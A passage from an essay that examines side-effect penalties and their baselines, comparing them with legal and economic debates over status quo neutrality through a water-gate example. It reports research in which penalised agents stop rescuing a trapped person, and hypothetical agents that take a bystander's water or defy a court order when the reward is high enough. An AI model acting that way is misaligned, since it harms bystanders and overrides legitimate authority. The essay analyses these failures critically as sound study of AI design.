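The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful step and falls after a harmless one. If the designer accepts harm in 5% of steps and uses a step size of 0.1, each harmful step raises the weight by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Once the weight is high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action. The guarantee that harm will stay near the target therefore depends on the baseline action itself doing little harm, as measured by a loss the designer chooses. At the water gate, standing by while A evicts B would count as doing little harm only if the loss left out what happens to B.

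*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows baselines other than inaction. It penalizes an action according to how often it does harm compared with a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from an existing policy. One of its examples compares surgery with less invasive treatment. It does give a moral reason for the penalty, which is that a good expected outcome may not justify a substantial risk of harm.

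*RLVP* (2026), on training agents with verifiable penalties, advises designers to penalize "*commission*, never omission". This is one of four rules for preventing training from collapsing into inaction, though it sounds like a moral doctrine. In runs with a penalty but no reward for the task, success always fell to zero. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), a test of language-model agents, scores each decision against the best one available instead of a no-op baseline. In its simulated worlds, reading something can be a harmful side effect, because it can remove the option of making a change that the agent needs to make later.

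Research on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, often aims for moral neutrality. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes corrigibility as an "amoral" target. It defines its no-op as an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is what the agent believes about the world just before it acts. A court order that took effect during that step would count as a change, but it would not under the usual stepwise baseline. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that designers can apply to any goal, which would include keeping B's share at 1 unit. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is less neutral because it specifies when an agent should accept shutdown, on the grounds that different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances.

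Marklund and colleagues use the world without the agent as the dividing line between good and bad performance, which is the use Krakovna said a baseline was not intended for. In their main example, they assume that people tend to improve the world by the designer's standards. They acknowledge that the world without the agent could have a negative value if people made things worse, but they call such cases contrived. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead write an aversion to inequality of human power directly into the objective.

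*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes an experiment in which an agent with a side-effects penalty rarely rescued a trapped person unless it was also rewarded for helping. The experiment is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. On one board, a person is trapped in a vat that stands on the agent's shortest route to its goal. With only the task reward, the agent smashed the vat to get through, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes without the agent trying to. With a side-effects penalty measured from the stepwise inaction baseline, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Smashing the vat was irreversible and incurred a penalty, while leaving the person inside did not, because the person was trapped in the baseline too. Keeping that baseline and adding a separate reward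 for improving the other person's prospects raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

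## The view that the present state of the world shows what people want

Most of what a household robot finds is already as people want it, unlike the baseline in the vat experiment, which included a trapped person who surely didn't want to be there. The vases are whole and the floor is clean because somebody has taken care of them. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, argue that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so most ways of changing it will make it worse. Doing nothing will therefore often be one of a robot's better options. Conservative philosophers favour what exists for other reasons, but this argument treats the present state as evidence of what people want. Lindner and colleagues, in their survey of impact penalties, say that such penalties are built on this assumption.

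The argument is convincing for things unrelated to the agent's task. A robot carrying plates chooses its route for speed, so any effect it has on a vase is an accident, and accidents spoil careful arrangements far more often than they improve them. The odds are different when somebody has planned a change as an improvement, such as the court's reform of the water supply.

The argument also supports some baselines better than others. According to Turner and colleagues, the starting-state baseline assumes that "the state is initially configured" to suit the right objective. The inaction baseline assumes that "processes initially configure" it that way, and the stepwise inaction baseline assumes that "processes continually reconfigure in response to the agent's actions". An intact vase is direct evidence for the first assumption because it shows that people have looked after the vase so far.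 It is weaker evidence for the second, since a burglar may be about to knock it over. The third also requires that people can respond to what the agent does, and farmer B may be unable to.

### What an unbroken vase shows about Alice

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned the argument into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. She would already have broken the vase if she wanted it broken, and would probably have knocked it over while walking around the room if she didn't care about it. Since the vase is whole, she probably wants it that way. The robot can infer much less about whether Alice likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

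The algorithm describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = θ · f(s), where f(s) is the list for state s and θ is the list of weights. The robot has to infer θ. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before it arrived and that she chose fairly well. When two actions were about equally good for her, she picked almost at random, and when one was much better, she nearly always took it. For any given θ, these assumptions determine how likely each possible past is, and therefore how likely Alice was to leave the room as the robot finds it:

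p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in s₀

Here s₀ is the observed state and τ is a possible sequence of states and actions leading to it. The algorithm looks for the weights θ that make the observed state most likely, while favouring values close to zero.

An intact vase can be strong evidence that someone cares about it. Suppose that Alice has crossed the room ten times and could choose each time between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the chance that it survives all ten crossings is 1 in 1,024. If she cares enough to take the safe route 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The vase is therefore over 900 times more likely to be intact if she cares that much.

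The robot then combines what it has inferred with the task it was given:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

θ_spec contains the weights that the designers wrote for the task, and λ sets how much the task counts. The inferred reward does the job of an impact penalty, but it can also count some changes as good. An ordinary penalty can't do this. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that buys coffee instead of making it, because making it would have an impact on the water and the coffee machine.

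### The five tests

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five gridworlds. They wrote the features by hand and gave the robot a complete model of how each world worked. They compared it with three other agents: one that followed only the task reward, one that was penalized for any change in the features since the start, and one that used relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| Agent | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, full task reward | Batteries, partial task reward | Vase far from Alice |
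|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Penalty for any change since the start | Pass | Fail | Fail | Only with a small penalty | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Only with a small penalty | Fail | Pass |
| Inferred preferences | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The toy train ran around a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. The agent penalized for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The inference algorithm put no weight on the train's position, because a preference about it did not help explain what Alice had left behind.

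In the apple test, the designers gave the robot no task. The basket had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples, so the robot inferred that she wanted apples picked and kept picking them. Neither of the agents penalized for change picked any, because a penalty can only discourage change.

In the battery test, the agent had to use up batteries to keep the train running. The train needed a new battery every ten steps, and nobody replenished the supply. When the task reward covered only the purple door, both penalized agents let the train stop, because they counted using a battery as a side effect. The inference algorithm found the train running and one battery missing, and it kept the train supplied. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting to get rid of them would explain the missing battery almost as well as wanting to keep the train running.

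The algorithm failed the last test because Alice's route never went near the vase. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition gave the robot no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, its inference also included pasts in which she had to avoid the vase, and it left the vase alone.

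If the algorithm assumed that Alice had been acting for longer than she really had, it still tended to infer correctly what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that someone protected it. But it became worse at inferring tasks, because someone who had picked only two apples in 100 steps could not have wanted apples very much.

### Simulating the past backwards

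Considering every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained neural networks to work backwards from the observed state, repeatedly estimating the last action and the state before it. The program then runs forwards from the earliest state in each reconstructed past, choosing the actions a person would take if they had the reward it currently attributes to the user. If the vase stays whole in the backward run but breaks in the forward run, the program raises the value it gives to an intact vase. It repeats this process until the two runs roughly agree.

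They tested the method on simulated bodies with realistic physics. From one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over. It was less successful at other tasks. At running backwards, it scored 5,730 from one snapshot, compared with 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. A far simpler method, which rewarded the agent only for resembling the snapshot, scored 12,443. But the simple method scored only 6 at keeping a pole upright, where the full method averaged 303 with large differences between runs, and it could not imitate balancing on one leg at all. Copying the present state can be enough for some tasks, but not for those where an agent has to work out how that state came about.

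Both algorithms use a model of how the world works to separate what the person could not control from what they deliberately arranged. Things the person could have changed but had no time for are harder to interpret. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* gives the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his messy room, so the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. In the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah warns of a "status quo bias", in which the inferred reward will probably favour the observed state strongly because the method assumes that the state already suits the person. A robot will usually need other evidence about preferences before it has a reason to change anything.

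### One person's room and two people's water

Bob has too little time to change his room, whereas Farmer B lacks the power to change the water supply. The algorithm has even more trouble with Farmer B's case because it models only one person. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* concedes that in any realistic environment many people act at once and constrain one another. The state of the world results from what all of them do, and the paper expects this to require new algorithms.

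Suppose one person owned both fields and set the gate to send 9 units of water to the first and 1 to the second. The split would be good evidence of what that person wanted. They might, for example, grow rice in the first field and leave the second nearly fallow. If A owns the first field and B the second, the same split may show only that A controls the gate. The gate and the water look the same in both cases, so an algorithm that assumes a single person will infer the same preferences from both.

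The error could grow with time. If the algorithm treats a vase's longer survival as stronger evidence that Alice cares about it, it should also treat a century-old split as stronger evidence than a week-old one. But the old split may have lasted because B's family never had the money to challenge it.

### Weights that make any split look best

Welfare economics offers a way to state exactly what this reading of the split assumes. In 1960, Takashi Negishi proved that one can find the outcome of a competitive market by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, provided the weights are chosen so that nobody exceeds their budget. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that each person's Negishi weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility, the extra welfare they would get from one more unit of consumption. An extra unit usually adds less to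 the welfare of someone who already has a lot, so richer people get larger weights.

For the two farmers, let each person's welfare be the natural logarithm of their water. If A has x units, B has 10 − x, and the weighted total is

W = a · ln(x) + b · ln(10 − x)

where a and b are the weights on A's and B's welfare. A little more water adds welfare at the rate a/x when it goes to A and b/(10 − x) when it goes to B. W is highest when these rates are equal, because otherwise moving some water to the farmer with the higher rate would increase it. For the present split to be the best one, a/9 must therefore equal b/1. This makes a nine times b, so the weights are 9 and 1.

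| Split | Total welfare with equal weights | Total welfare with weights 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 19.78 |
| (8, 2) | 2.77 | 19.41 |
| (6, 4) | 3.18 | 17.51 |
| (5, 5) | 3.22 | 16.09 |

With equal weights, each step towards an even split is an improvement. With weights of 9 and 1, any transfer between A and B is a loss, whichever direction it goes.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), a short note from an economic research organisation, observes that when welfare is logarithmic, Negishi weights are each person's wealth. The same procedure would therefore justify any split in which both farmers have some water. After the court's reform, the weights would be 6 and 4, and the reformed split would look best. Since every such split passes the test, passing it is no evidence that people want that split.

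Shah and colleagues did not apply their algorithm to wealth. But suppose a designer gave it the logarithms of A's and B's water as its two features, and told it to assume that one person had set the gate exactly as they wished. For (9, 1) to be the best choice, the weights on those features would have to be in the ratio 9 to 1. An agent that acted on these weights would treat A's welfare as nine times as important as B's.

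### The dispute in climate economics

Economists have argued about these weights in models used to find the best climate policy. In many models that divide the world into regions, the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. An extra dollar adds more welfare in a poor region than in a rich one, so without weights the best policy would redistribute income until all regions were equal. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how modellers prevent this. They run the model with no trade or transfers between regions, use the results to calculate weights that make an extra dollar count equally everywhere, and then run the model again with those weights fixed.

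Stanton objects that the weights "freeze the current distribution of income between world regions", and that most people who use the results have never heard of the weights. The models are also inconsistent. They count a dollar as worth more to a poorer generation than to a richer one. The present generation is usually the poorer one, so paying now to prevent future damage looks less worthwhile. But the weights cancel the same principle when the models compare regions.

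Modellers have mostly defended the weights on practical grounds. Stanton quotes Keller and colleagues, who accept that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare, but say that without the weights the much larger problem of underdevelopment would overshadow climate change. Lang quotes William Nordhaus, whose RICE model uses Negishi weights, as saying that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling moral force. This resembles Krakovna's reply that a baseline is not meant to indicate what should happen. That is fair if people use the model only to predict where markets would settle, but it doesn't justify recommending the result as the best policy.

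Stanton writes that Negishi-weighted advice would be optimal only in a world where global redistribution cannot happen. Equitable Growth argues that it would not be optimal even there, because a government that could not redistribute income could still give everyone's welfare equal weight when choosing among its remaining policies.

Lang shows how much this matters by counting everyone's welfare equally in RICE while ruling out transfers between regions. If all regions have to share one carbon price, the best price for 2025 is about 15% higher than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ between regions, total emissions are 21% lower. The shared price rises mainly because of Africa, which has the highest marginal climate damage and the fastest population growth in the model. Africa would choose a shared price more than twice as high as the United States would, but Negishi weights give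 its people's welfare little influence. Equal weights would not always lead to a stricter policy, since the result depends on how climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions fall on rich and poor regions.

A ban on transfers is also different from unequal weights at the water gate. Suppose the agent may not move water from one farmer to the other, but must choose whether a repair uses up 1 unit of A's water or half a unit of B's. With weights of 9 and 1, A's loss counts as 1.06 and B's as 0.69, so the agent takes half of B's water. With equal weights, A's loss counts as only 0.12, so the agent takes the water from A. A designer can therefore forbid the agent to redistribute water without also giving more weight to the farmer who has more.

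### Replies from the defenders

One reply is that the inference was meant for preferences that rich and poor people share, such as not wanting their vases broken, and not for the distribution of wealth. Shah and colleagues suggest dividing what a person wants into a current task and background conditions, such as intact vases, that the person wants whatever the task. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect people to share most of these background conditions, and propose modelling several people who have different tasks but the same background conditions.

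This is a good defence of the inference, but it doesn't support a baseline that treats the present holdings as zero impact. A wants to keep 9 units and B wants more than 1, so they don't both want to preserve the split. An algorithm that looked for shared conditions could learn from the farmers not to smash the gate, but it shouldn't infer from them where to set it.

Another reply is that a better model could represent the farmers separately, including what each of them was able to do. The existing algorithms already take account of what a single person could and could not affect. Alice had no real opportunity to break the vase far from her route, so they infer nothing about her wishes from its survival. If the model included B's inability to open the gate, it would likewise infer nothing from B's single unit about how much water B wants. But the algorithm would need information about who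 had power over what, which a snapshot of the fields may not provide. Even if it correctly inferred what each farmer wanted, the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each of them.

Shah and colleagues also treat the inferred reward as only a first estimate, which the robot revises as it interacts further with the person. They suggest that the robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred, and ask her what to do. This works well in a house with one owner, but at the water gate it would help B only if the agent asked B as well as A.

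### When change would be an improvement

Treating every change as suspect can lead to bad choices even when people agree about what is good. In the chemical plant example from Lindner and colleagues, the penalty depends on the mass of waste, and an idle plant releases none. Two reactions might each earn 10 points, while one releases 1 tonne of toxic waste and the other releases 3 tonnes of harmless oxygen. With a penalty of β per tonne, the toxic reaction scores 10 − β and the oxygen reaction scores 10 − 3β. The agent chooses the toxic reaction if β is below 10 and leaves the plant idle if β is above 10, so no positive β makes it choose the oxygen reaction.

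Inferring preferences could help here. If people living near the plant had clearly made an effort to keep toxic waste out of their river, an agent could infer that they cared about the waste and give it more weight than the oxygen.

Lindner and colleagues' other example, the agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide, is harder, because the present state of the air is a poor guide to what people want. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but their algorithm would not infer this, because human activity didn't put the oxygen there. People did release much of the carbon dioxide, but as a side effect of pursuing other things. An algorithm designed on the assumption that people had chosen what the atmosphere contains might infer that they wanted more carbon dioxide in it.

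## The view that leaving existing holdings alone is already a choice about justice

The present split of the water may be poor evidence of what the farmers want, but a designer might still think it neutral to leave the split alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term status quo neutrality for the assumption that respecting what people already have is neutral while changing it takes sides. For a century, critics in law and political philosophy have argued against this assumption on the grounds that governments create and enforce existing holdings, so leaving those holdings in place is a policy that needs reasons like any other. They are criticizing a claim about neutrality, not the psychological habit of preferring things as they are.

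### Hale on the force behind property

The Columbia law professor Robert Hale gave an early version of this view in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted a government that stopped private people from compelling one another and otherwise left most economic matters alone. Hale replied that such a government would still use force throughout the economy by enforcing property rights.

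When the state protects an owner's right to something, it makes everyone else leave that thing alone, including people who would take it without violence. Only the owner can lift this duty, and may charge for doing so. In Hale's example, the owner of a bag of peanuts charges five cents. No law forbids eating, but the law of property forbids a person who owns nothing to eat any particular food, farm any particular field or use any particular machine without an owner's consent. Since owners rarely consent for nothing, the person has to work for one of them. Hale concludes that the law of property "coerces people into working for factory owners".

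Workers can also threaten to withhold their labour, and customers their money. In Hale's account, each person's income depends on the strength of these threats, which the law influences by deciding who owns what. Handing a factory to public officials or a union would change who exercised constraint without reducing the amount of it.

At the water gate, B gets 1 unit because a steel plate holds back the rest and because the police would stop B from lifting it. Leaving the gate alone keeps both the plate and the police enforcement in place.

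Libertarians object that this stretches the word "coercion" too far. An essay from the Mises Institute makes this objection against Friedrich Hayek, arguing that physical violence differs in kind from peaceful pressure such as nagging. Hale's examples are harder to dismiss, because property rights are backed by physical force. A libertarian can answer that the state uses this force only to defend what rightfully belongs to the owner. But that answer depends on the owner's right to the property, and no longer on a claim that force is absent.

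Bleeding Heart Libertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?* disagrees with Hale's present-day admirers on the left and right, who treat his argument as an indictment of capitalism. The argument can't indict capitalism by itself, because any system of property that replaced it would coerce people too. Hale accepted this, and wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He also took seriously some reasons for leaving unequal holdings alone, such as preserving the incentive to produce and avoiding hardship for people who had paid full price for a right that the state then took away.

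### Sunstein on the bakers' hours

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a law that barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. The majority held that the limit violated liberty of contract (Reason, *Lochner and Liberty*). Many critics blame the judges for overruling a legislature, but Sunstein's 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy" criticises the decision on different grounds. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003) summarises Sunstein's argument and then disputes it.

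Judges had built up the common law of property and contract case by case, and that law determined what bakers and their employers could bargain with. According to Sunstein, the Court treated the resulting bargains as part of nature instead of a product of law. It used them as the baseline for judging state action, so a law that improved the bakers' terms looked like taking from one group to give to another. But if the state also made the common law, it is responsible for the old terms as well as the new ones, and a judge can't call the old ones neutral merely because they came first.

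Amar (2018), in *Against Lochner*, also doubts that liberty of contract explains the ruling. The same Court accepted laws against gambling, and against unsafe work in mines even when competent adults had agreed to it.

In *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State. The Court described wages too low to live on as, in effect, a subsidy from the community to the employer. Sunstein reads the case as changing the baseline from existing wages to a living wage. A minimum wage takes money from employers if the baseline is existing wages, but if the baseline is a living wage, the lack of a minimum wage takes money from the community, which has to support the workers.

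Bernstein argues that Sunstein's history is wrong because the Court did not regard the common law as natural, did not set out to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and abandoned *Lochner* for reasons other than noticing a mistaken baseline. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his article was not a work of legal history, but maintained that the Court had relied on common-law baselines. If Bernstein is right, Sunstein chose a bad example, but the reasoning about baselines doesn't depend on what the judges of 1905 thought.

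In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), Sunstein requires governments to have public reasons even for leaving things as they are. Robert Bennett objects in a 1994 review, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, that the same book warmly defends private property, because secure holdings let people plan, invest and stay independent of the state. Sunstein can answer that this is the sort of reason his theory asks for. But Bennett also doubts that anyone could apply the theory one measure at a time. A government that re-examined every holding whenever it considered a new rule would destroy the security that made holdings worth protecting.

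### Cedars and apple trees

A dispute over trees shows more plainly how a state can choose by doing nothing. Cedar-apple rust is a fungus that needs both red cedars and apple trees to complete its life cycle. It barely harms the cedars but spoils the apples and can kill the apple trees. A Virginia law of 1914 made owners fell cedars that stood too close to a threatened orchard, and legislators later set the distance at two miles. Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, describes how Dr Casper Miller, who had about 200 cedars along a driveway, went to court with two relatives. They received $100 for the cost of felling and could keep the wood, but they got nothing for the loss in property value, which they put at $5,000 to $7,000.

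The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1928. Justice Stone wrote in the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) that it would have been "none the less a choice" if the state had done nothing and let the orchards be damaged.

Suppose an agent had to decide whether to fell cedars worth $5,000 or let the rust destroy apples worth $50,000. If its penalty used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases, the agent would lose reward for felling the cedars but not for letting the apples spoil, because the rust would have spoiled them if the agent had done nothing. Under the starting-state baseline, it would lose ten times as much reward for letting the rust spread as for felling the cedars. If no other reward were at stake, the designer's choice of baseline would decide which owners bear the loss.

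Fischel objects that Virginia's choice was not arbitrary, because people commonly agreed in this and similar conflicts that the resource with the higher commercial value should take priority. The law passed 88 to 0, and Miller, then a member of the legislature, voted for it. This is a good answer to the claim that a state without a neutral baseline can only pick sides at random. But the growers won because people shared a standard that ranked apples above cedars, and an impact penalty contains no such standard unless the designer writes one into the values and weights. People also did not always agree. In Shepherdstown, West Virginia, felling did little good because nobody could touch the cedars across the river in Maryland, and residents fought the cutting in the legislature, in the courts and where the trees stood.

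### Murphy and Nagel on pre-tax income

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel made a similar argument about taxes in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). People can earn their incomes only in a market with courts, police, money and enforceable contracts, which a government has to pay for through taxes. Without taxes, they would not have the same salaries. People often judge a tax by the share it takes of what someone earned, which wrongly assumes that the earnings belonged to that person before the government was involved. On this view, people own what the whole system of law, including tax law, leaves them with, and it is the whole system that can be fair or unfair.

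Suppose one person earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 in tax, while another earns $20,000 and pays $2,000. Someone who starts from pre-tax income asks whether it is fair for the first to pay fifteen times as much tax as the second. Murphy and Nagel would ask whether a system that leaves one person with $70,000 and the other with $18,000 is better than the alternatives. They could end up supporting higher or lower taxes, depending on what justice requires.

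Hale had made nearly the same point with the example of a street-car conductor who gives one passenger $4.95 in change and another five cents, because the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Someone who didn't see them pay might think the conductor was favouring the first passenger. Hale thought that people who complain about unequal taxes similarly forget the unequal property rights that the government gave out beforehand.

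The best-known objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow. People might need a government to enjoy something and still have a claim to it that no government created. Without police many people would be in danger, but their claim not to be murdered doesn't come from the police. Followers of John Locke believe that labour creates a claim to property that is likewise independent of government, and Robert Nozick built a theory of justice on how people acquire and transfer such claims. A defender of Murphy and Nagel can reply that a claim of this kind would hardly determine a particular salary. A surgeon's pay depends on licensing rules, patents and public hospitals, so even a Lockean would need to say which of these arrangements are just before treating that pay as a starting point.

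### From a court to a household robot

An impact penalty assigns the burden of justification much as status quo neutrality does. With the starting-state baseline and a scaling factor β of 1, the agent will move the water from (9, 1) to (5, 5) only for a task reward above 8. If the designer had set the baseline at (5, 5), the agent would incur a penalty of 8 for leaving the water at (9, 1). Sunstein would demand that the designer justify measuring impact from one split rather than the other.

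The *Lochner* Court most resembles an agent with the starting-state baseline. The Court stopped a reform that a legislature had already adopted, just as the agent at the gate blocks the court's order. An agent with the inaction baseline lets the reform through, so the critique has less force against that agent. But it also does nothing while A evicts B, and Hale's argument applies to the eviction, because an eviction usually works only if officials are ready to enforce it.

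The comparison fails because a household robot lacks a court's authority to settle who owns what and have officials enforce its rulings. When the robot leaves the neighbour's silver in the drawer, it doesn't confirm the neighbour's title to it, and a court could still give the silver to someone else. The critics were writing about institutions that make and enforce rules of ownership and so can't avoid having some rule, but a robot can mop a floor without one.

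The agent at the water gate falls somewhere in between. It can't decide who owns the water, but it operates the plate that keeps B from having more. Programs that lock a tenant's door or cut off a customer's electricity are in the same position. When such an agent does nothing for a time step, someone remains shut out, and the agent is part of the enforcement that Hale described. The penalty formula is the same for the mopping robot and the gate, so a designer can't tell from it which of the two positions an agent is in.

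### Who can outweigh the penalty

A property right that a court upholds is also firmer than an impact penalty, because a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose A, the principal, has 6 units and B has 4, and the agent earns 3 points each week that it brings A one more unit. Taking the unit from B incurs a penalty of 2, so the agent still gains 1 point. B may want the unit back just as much, but only the principal can set the agent's task.

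Under the stepwise inaction baseline, this happens every week, because each new split becomes part of the next baseline. After four weeks B has nothing. The inaction baseline gives B more protection. In the second week, taking another unit would score 3 − 4 = −1, while returning the first would score 0, so an agent that looked only one week ahead would return it. To get the agent to take a second unit, A would have to make the task worth more.

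People who can set tasks can therefore get the changes they want if the reward is high enough, while bystanders can at most keep what they have in the baseline. This asymmetry would exist without the penalty, since A's agent would then take B's water for any reward above zero. A designer could protect B better by raising β, but B would still have no way to ask for anything. A higher β also discourages accidental help to bystanders, as when the penalized agents stopped freeing the person trapped in the vat.

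Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes power to do things from power over other people, and observes that AI increases the first mainly for those with access to it, who generally already have advantages. When A and B share a water channel, the agent gives A both kinds of power, because A can draw more water and can also determine how much is left for B.

### Critics of machine learning in general

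Lazar and others who make this critique are writing about AI as a whole. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that computer scientists try to stay neutral and end up affirming existing power relations. Zajko writes that conservatism is the default in the field, "while radical alternatives require justification", which is almost exactly Sunstein's complaint. Zajko grants that parts of the existing order are worth keeping, but objects that a conservative default rules out alternatives in advance. For example, people may build software to help the police reduce crime without asking whether the police are the right institution for the job.

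*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines optimisation, the mathematical search for the best available decision. A designer begins by listing the options open to a decision-maker, and so avoids asking who is in control and whether they should be. If the model also leaves out other people's goals, its solution may serve only narrow interests. The water gate model also omits the question of who should be in control, since it assumes that an agent sets the gate and that somebody gives the agent its task.

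None of these three works is about impact penalties, and the mechanisms they describe are different. Zajko writes largely about systems that learn from records of an unequal society, and about the companies that pay for those systems. An impact penalty would favour the baseline even if every record were accurate and the designers had no commercial motive, because its formula penalises departures from the baseline.

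Researchers who study impact penalties have come close to the critique while addressing other questions. Turner and colleagues' list of assumptions and Shah's warning about status quo bias both concern whether the agent will learn or keep the right objective. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* comes closest, but it examines how an assistant affects a bystander's power, not whether the bystander's share was fair to begin with.

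### Buchanan on starting from where we are

The economist James Buchanan accepted that present holdings might have no moral merit but still thought that reform should begin from them. "We start from here, from where we are", he wrote in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He argued that only the people who would have to live under new rules can agree to a change, and that they already have a particular history and particular holdings. He added, in the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, that there is no ideal general standard by which an observer could judge a community's legal structure.

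A reformer should therefore offer proposals and see whether people accept them. If a reform would make some people worse off, the reformer has to compensate them. A discussion of Buchanan's work published by Liberty Fund (2013) says that a reform fails if it can't win agreement, and that this procedure applies even when the status quo favours one group.

Buchanan expected the status quo to change. According to an Econlib article on the book, people continually compare their position with what they could get if everyone renegotiated the social contract now. Suppose that if the farmers' arrangement broke down, A would end up with 5 units and B with 2, and they would waste 3 in the struggle. B then has little reason to respect a split of (9, 1), and A would do better to offer (7, 3) than to risk a breakdown. But if B could expect only half a unit from a breakdown, B has no credible threat and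 must settle for 1.

Critics commonly object that requiring unanimity favors the present arrangement over every alternative, since one objector can keep it in place. Critics have concluded that slaveholders would have had to consent to abolition, or accept payment for it. Buchanan's defenders can reply that peaceful change usually needs the cooperation of those who stand to lose. That is sound advice for ending an injustice without a war, but it doesn't show that the slaveholders were entitled to the payment.

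The defence also only partly fits an impact penalty. Buchanan protects present holdings but gives people a procedure for changing them by agreement, whereas an impact penalty protects the baseline whether or not people agree to change it. If A and B agreed to move 3 units of water to B, an agent that counted absolute differences in water would still incur a penalty of 6 for moving them. It would make the transfer only if somebody gave it that task and the reward was high enough.

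### What a Pareto improvement inherits

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It seems to need no judgment about who deserves what. A penalty that counted only losses and covered everyone's interests would be zero for such a change and positive whenever somebody lost.

But whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on where people start. Suppose A earns $100 from each of its last 3 units of water, and B could earn $250 from each. If they start from (9, 1), B can buy those units at $150 each. A gives up $300 of earnings and receives $450, while B pays $450 and earns $750, so A gains $150 and B gains $300. If they had started from the court's split of (6, 4), B would already have the 3 units and would owe nothing. The same fields would get the same water, but B would be $450 richer and A $450 poorer than after the trade. Neither outcome leaves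 any further gain from trade, and they differ only because of the starting point. If B can't raise the $450, the trade from (9, 1) may not happen.

An economy is Pareto optimal when nobody can gain unless someone else loses. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen pointed out that this can be true when some people are starving and others live in luxury, provided that feeding the starving would make the rich worse off. He concluded that a society could be Pareto optimal and still be thoroughly repellent. If both farmers always want more water, every way of dividing the 10 units is Pareto optimal, including (10, 0).

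Economists who use the Pareto test can reply that they never meant it as a complete account of justice. It is appealing as a restriction on machines, because an agent that made only Pareto improvements would hurt nobody relative to the baseline. But the test can also rule out correcting a wrong. It should have ruled out A evicting B and taking the last unit, but once A has done so, it rules out returning the unit because that would make A worse off.

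### Whether a machine may redistribute

A defender of impact penalties can grant all of this and still want the agent to leave holdings alone, on the grounds that who may change a distribution is a separate question from which distribution is just. Suppose a household robot moves a tenth of its owner's savings to a famine charity. Even if the owner ought to have given the money, the robot had no more right to send it than a human housekeeper would have had. The robot might also be wrong about justice, and the people affected would have no vote or appeal to correct it. Lazar's account of power supports this argument, since it holds that justified power requires proper authority and a legitimate procedure as well as a good purpose.

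This is the best reply to the critique because it doesn't depend on the baseline being fair. On this view, the mopping robot should leave the silver in the drawer, whoever ought to own it, but the designers and the legislature are still accountable for the rules that the robot leaves in place.

By the same argument, a machine with no authority to change holdings has no authority to defend them against a court, which counts against the starting-state baseline. Being assigned the task by A doesn't give it authority to take B's water either. An agent that abstained from distributive questions would have to refuse that task however high the reward, whereas an agent with an impact penalty would take the water if the reward outweighed the penalty.

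Sometimes the principal does have authority. If the court tells the agent to reset the gate from (9, 1) to (6, 4), and nobody else will do it, the change is penalized 6 points under all three baselines. The agent will carry out the order only if the designers have made obeying the court worth more than 6 points. Otherwise it leaves the gate at (9, 1), and A keeps receiving 3 units a day that the court has awarded to B.

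## The view that harm must be measured from what people are owed

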